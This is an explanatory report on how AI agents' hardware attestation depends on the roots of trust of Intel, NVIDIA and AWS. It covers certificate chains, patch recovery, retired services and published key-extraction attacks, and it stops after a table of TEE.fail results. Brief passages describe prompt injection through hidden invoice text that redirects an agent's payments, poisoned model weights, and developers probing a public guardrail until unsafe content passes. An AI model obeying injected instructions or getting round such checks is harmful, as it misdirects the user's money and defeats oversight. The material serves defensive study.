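# Dependence of AI agent attestation on hardware vendors' roots of trust

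## How an AI agent's attestation depends on a chipmaker's keys

Attestation is a signed statement about a running machine's hardware and software that can be checked remotely. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, calls outside tools and acts for somebody with little supervision. Attestation matters for agents because the people who deal with them seldom run them. Another firm usually does, often on a computer in a third firm's data centre. The firm running the agent may promise that it uses a certain model, system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and safety filter, but the user cannot check this. Attestation replaces the promise with a signature from the machine's own chip. Users can trust that signature only because Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or a cloud provider holds or has certified the key used to make it.

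An agent's own records cannot prove the state of the machine it runs on. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, observes that a log of an agent's actions can carry valid signatures and still misdescribe the machine, because the software that writes the log is the software in doubt. Identity credentials have the same weakness. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), an agent can present a correctly issued credential while it runs a compromised model on tampered infrastructure. Better evidence has to come from the hardware, beneath the operator's software. Sokolov acknowledges that this "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", since the user then relies on the hardware vendor's word and on whoever checks the evidence instead of on the agent's operator.

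### Terms and roles

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine run inside a TEE. Intel's version is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, finds confidential VMs more practical for agents than Intel's older and narrower SGX enclaves, because an operator can move a full agent service into one, including its model server and tool adapters. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must be sound for the attestation to be reliable.

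When the machine loads software into the TEE, it computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of that software or its configuration. Changing one byte changes the hash. The TEE places the measurement in an attestation report, which Intel calls a quote, and a key in the machine signs the report. Someone must vouch for that key, and the chain of vouching ends at the root of trust, the key or component that a verifier accepts without further proof. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the remote attestation architecture published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses the term for components that need vouching because no evidence about them exists.

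Besides the administrators who set the rules for checking, the same document names five roles:

- The attester is the machine that produces the evidence.
- The verifier checks that evidence.
- The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for example by releasing a secret.
- The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device. Its endorsement may be a certificate for the device's key.
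- The reference value provider supplies reference values, the measurements a verifier expects to see from approved software.

Birkholz and colleagues allow one entity to fill several roles, as chip vendors do. Intel makes the processor, endorses its keys and runs a verifier, Intel Trust Authority. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes one NVIDIA service that publishes reference values for its GPUs, another that verifies reports against them, and a third that reports whether the certificates behind those values are still valid. NVIDIA can thus vouch for a GPU, publish the values its report must match and check whether it matches them.

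### One request for a payment credential

A company might buy supplies through an AI agent run by a start-up. The start-up rents a cloud server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and puts the agent's code, system prompt and model in a TDX virtual machine. The agent needs a payment credential to pay suppliers. The company keeps this credential in a key broker, a server that releases secrets only to machines that pass a check. The broker also acts as the verifier.

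The customer in this example is imaginary, but the technology exists. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system whose broker releases a disk decryption key only after the TDX measurements match recorded values. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that two language models ran on this combination of chips with a noticeable delay and lower throughput, and concludes that the setup is workable. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, summarizes its advice to the US and British governments in *Securing the Agentic Future*. It recommends key brokers like the one in the first paper and predicts that some agents will hold wallet keys and sign transactions.

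Before the agent requests attestation, the vendors equip their chips with keys, and the cloud provider registers its server with Intel. Intel then issues a certificate for the machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), a per-machine Intel key that certifies the keys used to sign attestation reports.

1. **Nonce.** The broker sends the agent an unpredictable number, a nonce, which must reappear in the signed report. A report that somebody recorded last month therefore fails.
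2. **Report.** The virtual machine asks the processor for a report. Intel's hardware fills in the measurements, and the agent adds the nonce and a fresh public key in a field for its own data. The GPU produces a second report on its own firmware and configuration. In the system of *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, the virtual machine embeds the GPU's report in that same field, so that one signature covers both.
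3. **Signature.** A small Intel program on the same server, the quoting enclave, confirms that the report came from this server and signs it. The GPU signs its report with its own key.
4. **Certificate chain.** The broker follows the certificates upward from each signing key until it reaches Intel's root certificate for the processor and NVIDIA's for the GPU. It has stored both roots in advance.
5. **Revocation check.** The broker looks up whether a vendor has revoked any certificate in the chain, that is, published a withdrawal of trust in it. It also checks whether the server's firmware has the patches the customer insists on.
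6. **Comparison of measurements.** The broker compares the virtual machine's measurement with the start-up's reference values, and the GPU's with NVIDIA's.
7. **Release.** The broker encrypts the credential to the public key from step 2. Only the virtual machine that asked for the report holds the matching private key.

| Step | Who must be honest and competent | Who must be online |
|---|---|---|
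| Nonce | The customer | The customer's broker, the cloud provider |
| Report | Intel (processor and TDX firmware), NVIDIA (GPU and its firmware) | The cloud provider |
| Signature | Intel (quoting enclave, protection of the key), NVIDIA (protection of the GPU's key) | The cloud provider, which hosts the signing service |
| Certificate chain | Intel and NVIDIA, as issuers of certificates | Nobody, if the broker has saved the certificates |
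| Revocation check | Intel and NVIDIA, which must notice bad keys and flaws and publish them | Intel at intervals, NVIDIA for certificate status |
| Comparison | The start-up or whoever reviewed its code, NVIDIA for the GPU's values | NVIDIA's reference-value service |
| Release | The customer | The customer's broker, the cloud provider |

The cloud provider appears only in the last column, while Intel and NVIDIA appear in both. The provider can cut the agent off, but if the design works as intended, it cannot read the credential or forge the report. According to Forough and colleagues, confidential computing exists mainly to defeat a malicious infrastructure operator.

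The customer could also leave the checking to somebody else. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the background-check model, the relying party sends the evidence to a verifier for evaluation. In the passport model, the agent gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to one relying party after another. This spares each relying party the technical work, but the result can go out of date. Either way, a customer who delegates to Intel Trust Authority relies on Intel's evaluation as well as its certificates. A customer with its own broker may still depend on the vendor's evaluation. In NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide to confidential containers, the workload owner sets up a broker called Trustee, which by default sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service for evaluation.

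### Four kinds of dependence

"Trusting the vendor" covers four different things, and they fail in different ways.

Anyone who controls a vendor's certificate-signing key, or who extracts an attestation key from a single chip, can forge a report that misstates what a machine is running. The forged report passes all seven steps, and the customer has nothing else to compare it with. Birkholz and colleagues trace this risk to manufacturing. If the manufacturer generates a key outside the chip and copies it in, somebody can steal it on the way. If the chip generates its own key, the private key stays inside, but an attacker may still get the manufacturer to endorse a key that the attacker controls. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from physical attacks, describes vendors as knowing either the attestation key or the secret from which the machine derives it.

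Attestation also depends on the vendor's silicon and firmware. Even if the keys are safe, a report can be false because the processor measured the wrong thing or let the server's operator into the virtual machine. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large models on TDX and the H100, explicitly assumes that Intel implemented the processor and the TDX module correctly and that the GPU hardware is trustworthy. A customer can test neither assumption and can only wait for the vendor to fix any flaws. In a process called TCB recovery, the vendor patches a flaw and changes how attestation reports unpatched machines. The customer therefore relies on the vendor to find its own mistakes and disclose them in a form that software can read.

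When an online service fails, the broker usually makes the opposite error and rejects an agent that has nothing wrong with it. Intel (2026) warns in its GPU attestation documentation that Intel Trust Authority issues no result for a combined check when NVIDIA's service is unavailable, and that the nonce can expire during a long delay. Caching helps with part of this, and Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* requires production users to cache its certificates and revocation data, but the data needed for verification expires 30 days after download. A customer whose payments have stopped will be tempted to accept expired data, which would turn the outage into a security problem.

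Of the four, continued support takes the longest to cause problems. Intel requires the operator to register a server again after a fix to platform firmware outside the TDX module, which is possible only if Intel still runs a registration service for that product. In a sample GPU result that Intel publishes, the certificate for the GPU's own key expires on the last day of 9999, but the certificates behind the reference values for its firmware and driver expire in October and December 2027. NVIDIA therefore has to keep signing reference values for as long as customers want to check that GPU, unless they accept expired certificates.

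Caching and self-run verifiers reduce reliance on a vendor's servers, but not on its keys or chips. Birkholz and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which the verifier stores the keys of particular machines and accepts no others. This excludes every other chip the vendor has endorsed, which protects the verifier if one of them has leaked its key. But the verifier's owner must first establish that the chosen machines are sound, either by asking the endorser or by analysing the device's security. Few customers of a purchasing agent can analyse a processor themselves.

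### What a valid report leaves open

If all the vendors have done their work and the check passes, the customer knows that genuine hardware started software with a known hash.

Attestation does not show that the agent will behave well. A supplier's invoice may contain hidden text instructing the model to pay a different account, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent follows the instruction, the money goes to the wrong account and every measurement still matches. Forough and colleagues point out that a TEE executes a flawed or misdirected agent as faithfully as a good one, and that a model whose weights were poisoned during training will still attest correctly. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, similarly finds that neither attestation nor an audit trail can establish that an agent's intent was legitimate.

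The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a software hash is meaningful only once it is linked to something like an audit. This is a problem for agents because start-ups treat their prompts and code as trade secrets. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes, a verifier who does not know the code learns only that something ran correctly. That survey proposes tying an audit of the private code to its hash. This is a sensible fix, but it adds the auditor to the parties who must be honest and competent.

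Not every report covers the model, either. In the purchasing example, the start-up had included the model and prompt in the measured image, but Sokolov points out that measuring the model takes an engineering commitment that not all deployments make. Some designs check the right things but don't use the hardware. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions just before each run, which is very close to what a user would ask for. But it does this in a simulation, within a single process, and produces no signed report that an outsider could check.

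A fresh nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the machine may have taken the measurements long before, at start-up. Forough and colleagues add that an operator can restore a confidential VM from an older snapshot, so that an agent attests correctly while working from stale memory. A purchasing agent restored this way could pay the same invoice twice.

The attestation report identifies a chip, but not where it is or who can open the server's case. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, and Forough and colleagues class invasive physical attacks as a residual risk that the platforms do not solve. A customer who wants to know who has custody of the server needs a separate statement from somebody in a position to know.

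### What agent builders now rest on these chains

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small, complete example. A developer claims that an agent's answers pass through an open-source safety filter, called a guardrail, and users want proof without seeing the developer's private prompts. The researchers placed the guardrail in a wrapper program inside an AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's form of TEE. The enclave measures the wrapper at launch but does not measure the private agent, which loads afterwards. For each answer, the enclave signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's input and the response. The user recomputes the measurement and the hash, then checks the signature against a certificate chain that ends at AWS.

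Verification caught every change when the researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100. Running inside the enclave slowed the guardrail and the answers by 25 to 38 percent. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could have run the agent, mainly because the enclave keeps its whole software environment in memory. Checking a report took the user about five milliseconds.

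Those attacks all come from the developer, and none come from AWS, the party at the top of the chain. Jin and colleagues state that they trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. They count it as an advantage that no additional auditor is needed, since the developer already uses AWS. That is true for the developer, but the user never chose AWS and now has to trust it instead of the developer, though AWS is probably more reliable.

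The proof also covers less than its name suggests. In the experiments, the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, and the model that judged whether content was safe, Llama Guard 3, both ran elsewhere and answered through an outside interface. The report therefore shows that attested code called those services, but the user must decide separately whether to trust their answers. Llama Guard 3 caught 54 percent of the unsafe content in the test data. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also keep testing content against it until something gets through. The researchers warn against advertising the result as proof of safety.

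Larger designs depend on more vendors. Forough and colleagues review seven systems in depth and single out Omega as one of the more complete. It runs agents on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs, and it treats models, add-on weights and tools as untrusted until it has measured them. Each agent includes its attested identity in messages to other agents, which can check it before cooperating. Every such check relies on both AMD and NVIDIA, because NVIDIA's confidential GPUs cannot anchor the system without a trusted processor. The review also cites a 2025 poll of more than 600 IT leaders on confidential computing, the underlying technology, which 18 percent had in production and 57 percent were testing. Those figures cover all uses, not only agents.

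The difficulty grows when agents delegate. A user's request may pass from a coordinating agent to a specialist and on to a tool server, each in a different TEE on different hardware. Forough and colleagues report that no current TEE architecture natively lets trust pass along such a chain, and they list this first among six open problems. Even if it were solved, the user would still have to trust the root of every vendor in the chain, and the chain would be only as secure as the weakest root. The other five problems concern protected memory stores, agent protocols, side channels (leaks through timing and similar signals), GPU performance and regulation. The survey's first trust assumption is that the hardware root of trust and its attestation mechanisms behave as specified, and the soundness of the vendors' roots is not among the six open problems.

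## Intel: the certificate chain and the services it has withdrawn

The processor half of the purchasing agent's check ends at the Intel SGX Root CA, a certificate that Intel issued to itself in 2018 and named after SGX, its older enclave technology. When TDX arrived, Intel reused the same root, much of the same signing software and the same certification service. Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023), who reviewed TDX at IBM, say its remote attestation relies on SGX. This mattered little while Intel was committed to both technologies, but in October 2026 Intel announced that it will phase out SGX. TDX attestation now needs a substitute for the parts it took from SGX.

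### The chain, link by link

Intel's root certificate has two branches. An intermediate authority on one branch signs certificates for individual machines, and a separate key on the other signs the data about which firmware versions Intel counts as patched. Anyone who controlled the root key could therefore certify machines that do not exist and declare them fully patched. The root certificate expires at the end of 2049.

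The PCK certificate sits below the intermediate authority. A PCK belongs to one machine at one patch level. The machine computes it from a secret in its hardware and the version numbers of its firmware, so a machine that installs a fix gets a new PCK and needs a new certificate. Intel also has the secret, so it can issue that certificate without collecting the key. For a server with one processor, Intel put the secret in the hardware during manufacture. Processors that share a server use common platform root keys, which the operator registers with Intel through a service outlined in Intel's *Services to Meet Today's Heightened Security Demands*. If the operator doesn't register them, the server may still be sound, but it has no certificate to show an outside party.

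Two small SGX enclaves, both written by Intel, do the signing. The Quoting Enclave generates the attestation key and uses it to sign the reports. The Provisioning Certification Enclave computes the private half of the PCK and uses it only to sign statements that an attestation key belongs to a particular Quoting Enclave on this machine. Both keys use the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA).

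When a TDX virtual machine asks for a report, the TDX module (the Intel firmware that manages confidential VMs) fills in the measurements and adds a cryptographic checksum that only the same machine can verify. The cloud provider's software passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, which runs outside the virtual machine. The enclave verifies the checksum and adds a signature that anybody can check. In an early white paper on TDX, Intel places the processor, the TDX module and the Quoting Enclave inside the trust boundary, and the provider's operating system, BIOS and administrators outside it.

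The finished report contains the attestation key, the signed statement about it and usually the PCK certificate. The broker starts from its stored copy of the root certificate and checks four signatures in turn: the root's signature on the intermediate authority's certificate, the intermediate authority's on the PCK certificate, the PCK key's on the statement about the Quoting Enclave, and the attestation key's on the report. These checks establish that the report came from an Intel machine. The broker needs more recent information to tell whether the machine is patched and whether Intel has withdrawn any of the certificates.

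### What the certification service supplies

Intel distributes that information through its Provisioning Certification Service, an online service that both sides of the check use.

| Item | What it tells the user | Who needs it | How long a copy lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCK certificate | This key belongs to an Intel machine at a stated patch level | The server's operator | Usually until the next firmware fix |
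| Revocation lists | Intel has withdrawn these certificates | The verifier | 30 days |
| TCB data | These firmware versions count as patched on this processor model | The verifier | 30 days |
| Identities of Intel's enclaves | These versions of the Quoting Enclave are genuine and current | The verifier | 30 days |

Operators and verifiers can cache the certificates and other attestation data that Intel issues, and large data centres run a local caching server so that machines do not each have to contact Intel. Intel signs every item, so whoever runs the cache cannot alter one undetected, but they can hand out an old copy until it expires.

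If Intel revokes a PCK certificate today, a broker with a three-week-old revocation list will keep accepting the machine for another nine days, even though the broker has followed every rule. Once the list expires, Intel's verification library reports the expired data separately from the machine's patch status, and the customer's policy determines what happens next. A strict broker rejects every Intel machine until it can reach Intel again, while a lenient one keeps working but doesn't learn of new revocations. A customer who worries more about accepting revoked machines before the list expires can download the lists daily. This adds little overhead, but it makes the broker contact Intel more often.

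### TCB recovery, step by step

The certification service also carries the news when Intel finds a flaw in its own products. On 12 August 2025 Intel (2025) disclosed a high-severity flaw in the memory subsystem of some Xeon 6 processors. With SGX or TDX in use, it could let an attacker write outside the permitted memory area and gain privileges. Intel handled it, along with several other flaws, in its twentieth TCB recovery. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* sets out who has to do what:

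1. On the day of disclosure, Intel publishes the fix, new TCB data under the recovery's number, and new PCK certificates.
2. The server's manufacturer builds the fix into a BIOS update. On the affected Xeon 6 servers, attestation reflects this fix only if the new microcode (the processor's internal instructions) comes from the BIOS chip, so the operator has to wait for the manufacturer.
3. The cloud provider installs the update and restarts the server.
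4. The provider obtains a certificate for the server's new PCK.
5. The customer's verifier downloads the new TCB data and compares the server's version numbers with it.

Intel can fix a flaw in the TDX module by releasing a new version, which an operator can load without restarting the server if the software managing its virtual machines supports this. Linux developers have been adding this support. According to *x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*, a June 2026 request to merge code into the Linux kernel, TDX users "really want this" because it lets them apply security updates without a reboot. Providers have a strong reason to delay a fix if installing it would interrupt thousands of customers.

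For the comparison in step 5, Intel's TCB data lists sets of version numbers for each processor model, from newest to oldest, with a status beside each set. The verification library goes down the list until it finds a set that the server meets or exceeds on every component, and uses that set's status as the label.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The firmware has every fix that the downloaded TCB data requires |
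| SWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but the software in the TEE needs its own defence against a known flaw |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but the operator may have to change a setting |
| OutOfDate | At least one required fix is missing |
| Revoked | Intel no longer considers this patch level trustworthy |

Two more labels indicate that a configuration change is needed and that one of the other conditions also applies. No label blocks anything by itself. The relying party decides which labels to accept, and Intel expects customers to choose differently depending on how much risk they tolerate.

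Intel publishes new TCB data on the day it discloses a flaw, but verifiers receive it that day only if they request the "early" version or specify the recovery by number. Those that make the default request get it 12 months later. The twenty-first recovery, for example, covers out-of-bounds memory flaws in TDX that Intel disclosed on 10 February 2026, and it enters the default data on 10 February 2027. Until then, a broker with default settings can label a server UpToDate even if it lacks the fixes for these flaws.

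Some delay is reasonable. If every unpatched server failed attestation on disclosure day, cloud customers would lose services before their providers could install the fix, and manufacturers may need weeks to prepare a BIOS. But a year is a long time to hand a payment credential to a machine with a published flaw. A customer of the purchasing agent would do better to request the early data and set a shorter grace period. Requesting the early data takes a single parameter, but the customer has to know about it.

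Customers who accept some outdated machines need to know which flaws apply, so Intel's library returns a list of security advisories. Intel acknowledges that, starting with the eighteenth recovery in autumn 2024, the library could omit advisories about the TDX module. The status label remained correct, so a broker that rejected every outdated machine was unaffected. A broker that made exceptions advisory by advisory could have accepted a machine because its worst flaw was missing from the list. Intel released a corrected library in late 2025.

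The procedure starts only when somebody, usually Intel, finds a flaw. In its yearly platform security report, Intel (2026) counts 31 vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware from 2023 to 2025, 26 of them found by its own staff. Google also examined TDX for nine months before its release, and Microsoft tested 29 lines of attack in 2024. Both companies sell TDX machines, so they have a stronger interest in finding flaws early than in publicising them. Intel publishes the TDX module's source code, so ordinary customers can read it, but they have no comparable way to examine the processor beneath it.

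Recovery also ends at some point in a processor's life. Intel warns that it may not evaluate whether new flaws affect processors past their servicing lifetime, and may omit those processors from its list of affected products. Such a processor still signs reports, and the signatures still verify, but customers may no longer learn about new flaws in it.

### The end of the EPID service

Intel has already shut down one complete attestation system, its first for SGX. That system used EPID (Enhanced Privacy ID), a signature scheme that lets a machine prove it belongs to a large group of genuine Intel machines without revealing which one it is. The relying party could not check these signatures alone, so it sent each report to the Intel Attestation Service, which returned a signed result.

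Intel discontinued all versions of this service on 2 April 2025. It explained that many products that used EPID had passed the end of their servicing lifetimes and that newer ones supported only the ECDSA system. Intel's *End of Life Announcement* gave users some warning of the closing date and noted that the company had restricted the service's development environment on 29 September 2024, six months earlier.

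Intel offered two replacements. Customers could send their reports to Intel Trust Authority, or they could check ECDSA reports themselves with Intel's software libraries. Either way, developers had to change both the program that requested reports and the one that checked them. Owners of older machines that supported only EPID also needed new hardware. Intel says its current registration and certification services cover selected Xeon E processors and Xeon Scalable processors from the third generation onward.

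Anyone who had kept Intel's signed attestation results could still verify them after the closure, because checking the signatures doesn't require a live service. But no one could verify new reports from EPID machines, because only Intel had been able to do so. The enclaves kept running and protecting their memory, but their owners could no longer prove this to anyone else.

Customers who moved to ECDSA and checked reports themselves became less dependent on Intel. Under EPID, an outage at Intel stopped every check at once, and Intel could in principle have refused to answer for a particular customer. With ECDSA, the customer's own broker evaluates the reports and can work from cached data for weeks. However, the change gave up some of the privacy EPID had provided, because a PCK certificate identifies a particular machine, so anyone who sees two reports from the same server can link them.

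### The retirement of older interfaces

A smaller withdrawal affected users who had already moved to ECDSA. Programs call the Provisioning Certification Service through numbered versions of its interface, and Intel first set 31 October 2025 as the date for dropping versions 2 and 3. In *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, Intel support forum moderator Scott_R_Intel then announced a six-month extension to 30 April 2026 and told remaining users to move to version 4 as soon as possible.

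The change required developers to point their software at new addresses and adapt it to version 4's formats, but it did not affect any processor or key. This was routine maintenance for teams that still looked after their code. The risk was to forgotten systems, such as a caching server that somebody set up in 2021 and never updated. Its stored data would still pass every check after the interface closed. When the last copies expired weeks later, verifiers that relied on the server would start to reject sound machines, and by then few people would connect the failure with a notice on a support forum.

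### The end of SGX

Intel's largest withdrawal, that of SGX itself, is still to come. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported on 12 October 2026 that Intel had announced the decision the previous Friday. Diamond Rapids, Intel's next generation of Xeon server processors, will be the last to include SGX, and Intel will concentrate on TDX instead. Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s. Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, expects the new chips in 2027. If the same support date applies to them, someone who buys a Diamond Rapids server for its SGX enclaves in 2028 may get only a few years of security updates.

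When Intel moved away from SGX on PC processors, it assured server customers that Xeon platforms were "full steam ahead" with the technology. It also stated on a support page that it had no current plans to deprecate SGX on Xeon Scalable processors. Both statements may have been accurate at the time, but they described current plans, and a customer designing a system to last ten years could easily have read them as commitments.

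The commercial reason for the decision is fairly clear. TDX suits cloud providers much better because it runs existing software with little change, whereas SGX requires developers to split a program and adapt the protected part to the enclave's restrictions. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) describes the decision as an implicit admission, after nine years, that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies.

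Most builders of AI agents will lose little, since they generally prefer confidential VMs already. Those who put one sensitive component, such as the code that holds an agent's wallet key, into an enclave so that attestation covered that code and almost nothing else will lose more. A TDX virtual machine adds a full operating system to the TCB. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The End of the SGX Era"), points out that organizations that use SGX to check particular software components will have to rethink their security design. Intel has published a guide for moving to TDX and confidential containers.

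TDX depends on SGX because both enclaves in its signing chain are SGX enclaves, which a Xeon without SGX cannot run. In June 2026, Intel's engineers proposed a substitute in a set of Linux patches called *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension*. The TDX module would sign reports itself, without a separate quoting service on the host.

DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is an industry standard for building a chain of keys while a machine starts. The hardware holds a secret unique to the device. Before running the first layer of firmware, it combines the secret with a hash of that firmware and passes on only the result. The first layer derives its keys from this result, computes a value for the second layer in the same way, and certifies the second layer's key. Altering a layer changes the values derived from then on, so the altered software cannot produce the genuine software's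 keys.

The change would benefit TDX users in three ways. The two SGX enclaves would no longer be in the TCB. The operator would no longer have to fetch a certificate from Intel before a machine could attest, because the report would contain all the evidence. According to the patch description, the new format also "moves away from Intel-proprietary formats", which should help anyone writing a verifier without Intel's libraries.

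Attestation would still depend on Intel as endorser. The verifier must trust the issuer of the certificate inside the report. A report also can't include flaws that Intel discovers after the report is generated, so the broker would keep collecting revocation and patch data from Intel. Existing verifiers would also need updates to support the new format, as they did when ECDSA replaced EPID.

Developers had not finished the work by 27 July 2026, when Edgecombe (2026), in *x86/virt/tdx*, was still commenting on the patches. The delay hardly matters for current hardware because TDX can fall back on the existing SGX method if DICE is unavailable, as Fang (2026) explains in the same discussion, *x86/virt/tdx*. Diamond Rapids will still have SGX and so could keep that fallback, but the generation after it will not have SGX. Intel therefore has one product generation to get DICE, or some other method,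 working in operating systems, clouds and customers' verifiers.

### Replacing the signature algorithms

No withdrawal so far has changed ECDSA or RSA, the two signature algorithms that today's attestation chains rely on. The vendors will eventually have to replace both, because a sufficiently large quantum computer could break them. P-256 and P-384 in the table are standard elliptic curves, and P-384 uses longer keys.

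| Chain | Signature on the report | Signatures on the certificates | What the silicon fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | ECDSA, P-256 | ECDSA, P-256 | A secret from which Intel's enclave computes the PCK; the signature algorithm itself is in software |
| AMD SEV-SNP | ECDSA, P-384 | RSA, 4096 bits | A secret from which firmware computes the signing key, and the boot code that checks the firmware's own signature |
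| NVIDIA H100 | ECDSA, P-384 | ECDSA, P-384 | The GPU's elliptic-curve identity key, set during manufacture |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | ECDSA, P-384 | ECDSA, P-384 | No algorithm that AWS has disclosed; AWS runs the signing system and can update it |

How hard a replacement would be depends largely on what is in the last column. Intel could ship a new enclave or TDX module that computes a different kind of key from the same hardware secret. AMD could do something similar in firmware, as long as the chip's fixed boot code can still verify that firmware safely. An H100 is harder to change because its identity is itself an elliptic-curve key. New firmware could create a second key of another type, but the old key would have to sign it.

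Intel has begun its move to quantum-resistant cryptography with the parts that it cannot easily change after a chip leaves the factory. It reports that its Xeon 6 processors with performance cores already authenticate their microcode with quantum-resistant methods, and that work on signing other firmware this way is nearly complete. Work on new standards for digital signatures and key exchange is still in progress. Intel says that all its new platforms will use quantum-resistant algorithms throughout by 2030. Its roadmap includes no separate date for attestation keys and no commitment for servers already in use, although Antipov notes that Intel is working on post-quantum support for TDX.

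Newer algorithms also carry risks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with its model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but a vendor that had built HAWK permanently into its chips would have been in a difficult position. This is a good argument for keeping signature algorithms in updatable software where possible.

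*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies first informed the US government, whose response is covered in the later discussion of government power. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, and both have brought forward their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. The statement does not give enough information to determine whether any attestation chain is affected.

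### Why a broken algorithm is worse than a stolen key

An attacker with one stolen PCK can forge attestation reports for one machine. Researchers have obtained such keys from working servers through physical attacks that Intel (2025) considers out of scope. Once Intel learns of a theft, it can add the key's certificate to a revocation list. Every other Intel machine remains trusted, and a customer who accepts only particular servers may not be affected.

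If ECDSA itself failed, an attacker could calculate private keys from public ones, which are in every certificate. Even if each calculation were slow and expensive, the attacker would need only the private key for Intel's root, because every verifier stores the matching public key. With that private key, the attacker could certify machines that do not exist, label them UpToDate and sign revocation lists that omit chosen entries. Intel could not fix this through revocation, since verifiers could not tell its lists from the attacker's. Theft of Intel's root key would do the same damage to Intel's customers, but a general break of elliptic-curve signatures would also affect AMD's reports and the NVIDIA and AWS chains.

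To recover, Intel would have to create a new root with a different algorithm and get it to every verifier without relying on the broken signatures. It would then have to work out which machines were genuine. The hardware secret that Intel shares with its processors could help, because Intel could use it to calculate what each machine's new key should be without trusting anything the old key had signed. A vendor without such a secret might have to bring machines in for inspection or replace them.

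It therefore matters a great deal whether the vendor replaces a key before or after its algorithm is broken. While the algorithm is still sound, the vendor can use the old key to sign the new one and move a whole fleet to it remotely. Once the algorithm is broken, that signature is worthless. Old attestation reports lose their value too. A firm that had saved them to prove which software its agent was running on a certain day could no longer rule out that they were forged later, unless it had also had them time-stamped with an algorithm that remained secure.

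## Intel: attestation keys taken from working servers

Stealing one machine's PCK does far less damage than breaking the algorithm behind every key, but people can already do it. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University took attestation keys from Intel servers in two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, which they disclosed in the autumn of 2025. Both required physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15.

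WireTap, which the researchers disclosed on 30 September, worked on SGX servers with older DDR4 memory. Its forged reports passed Intel's verification library. The researchers used one to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs its contracts inside SGX enclaves, and received the seed from which the network derives its encryption keys. They also broke the protections of three other networks, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE.

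TEE.fail, an attack published on 28 October 2025, works on newer hardware, including DDR5 memory and TDX. Six days earlier, the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) had written that the attacks then known did not directly apply to either.

### A key from a fully patched server

Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted a PCK from an Intel server with the status UpToDate. The server already had every fix that Intel's data required, so a stricter patching policy would not have helped its customers.

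Earlier research estimated that equipment for watching a server's memory traffic cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and they think a hobbyist could do the same. The attack works because the server always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so someone watching the traffic can recognise repeated values and work out a key.

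Intel's older version of SGX for PCs did not have this weakness because, as *TEE Anchor* explains, it varied the encryption with every write. Intel dropped that protection when it brought SGX to servers, to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The change made this attack possible, but it also made confidential AI practical on servers, since few language models would fit in 512 megabytes.

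With the stolen PCK, the researchers certified their own signing key, which had never been inside Intel's Quoting Enclave. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. One forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements but still verified as UpToDate.

A dishonest operator could do the same to the company with the purchasing agent. The operator would use a stolen key to sign a report containing the start-up's approved measurements, send it to the company's broker, and receive the payment credential on a computer with no TEE. The key could come from any Intel server the broker accepts, including one the start-up has never used.

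The researchers tested the attack on real software:

| Target | What the researchers used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain in TDX machines | The stolen PCK, against a non-production copy | An operator could read configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection |
| dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in TDX | The stolen PCK and a GPU report from a different computer | A notebook tool and a language-model front end passed attestation without any TEE protection |
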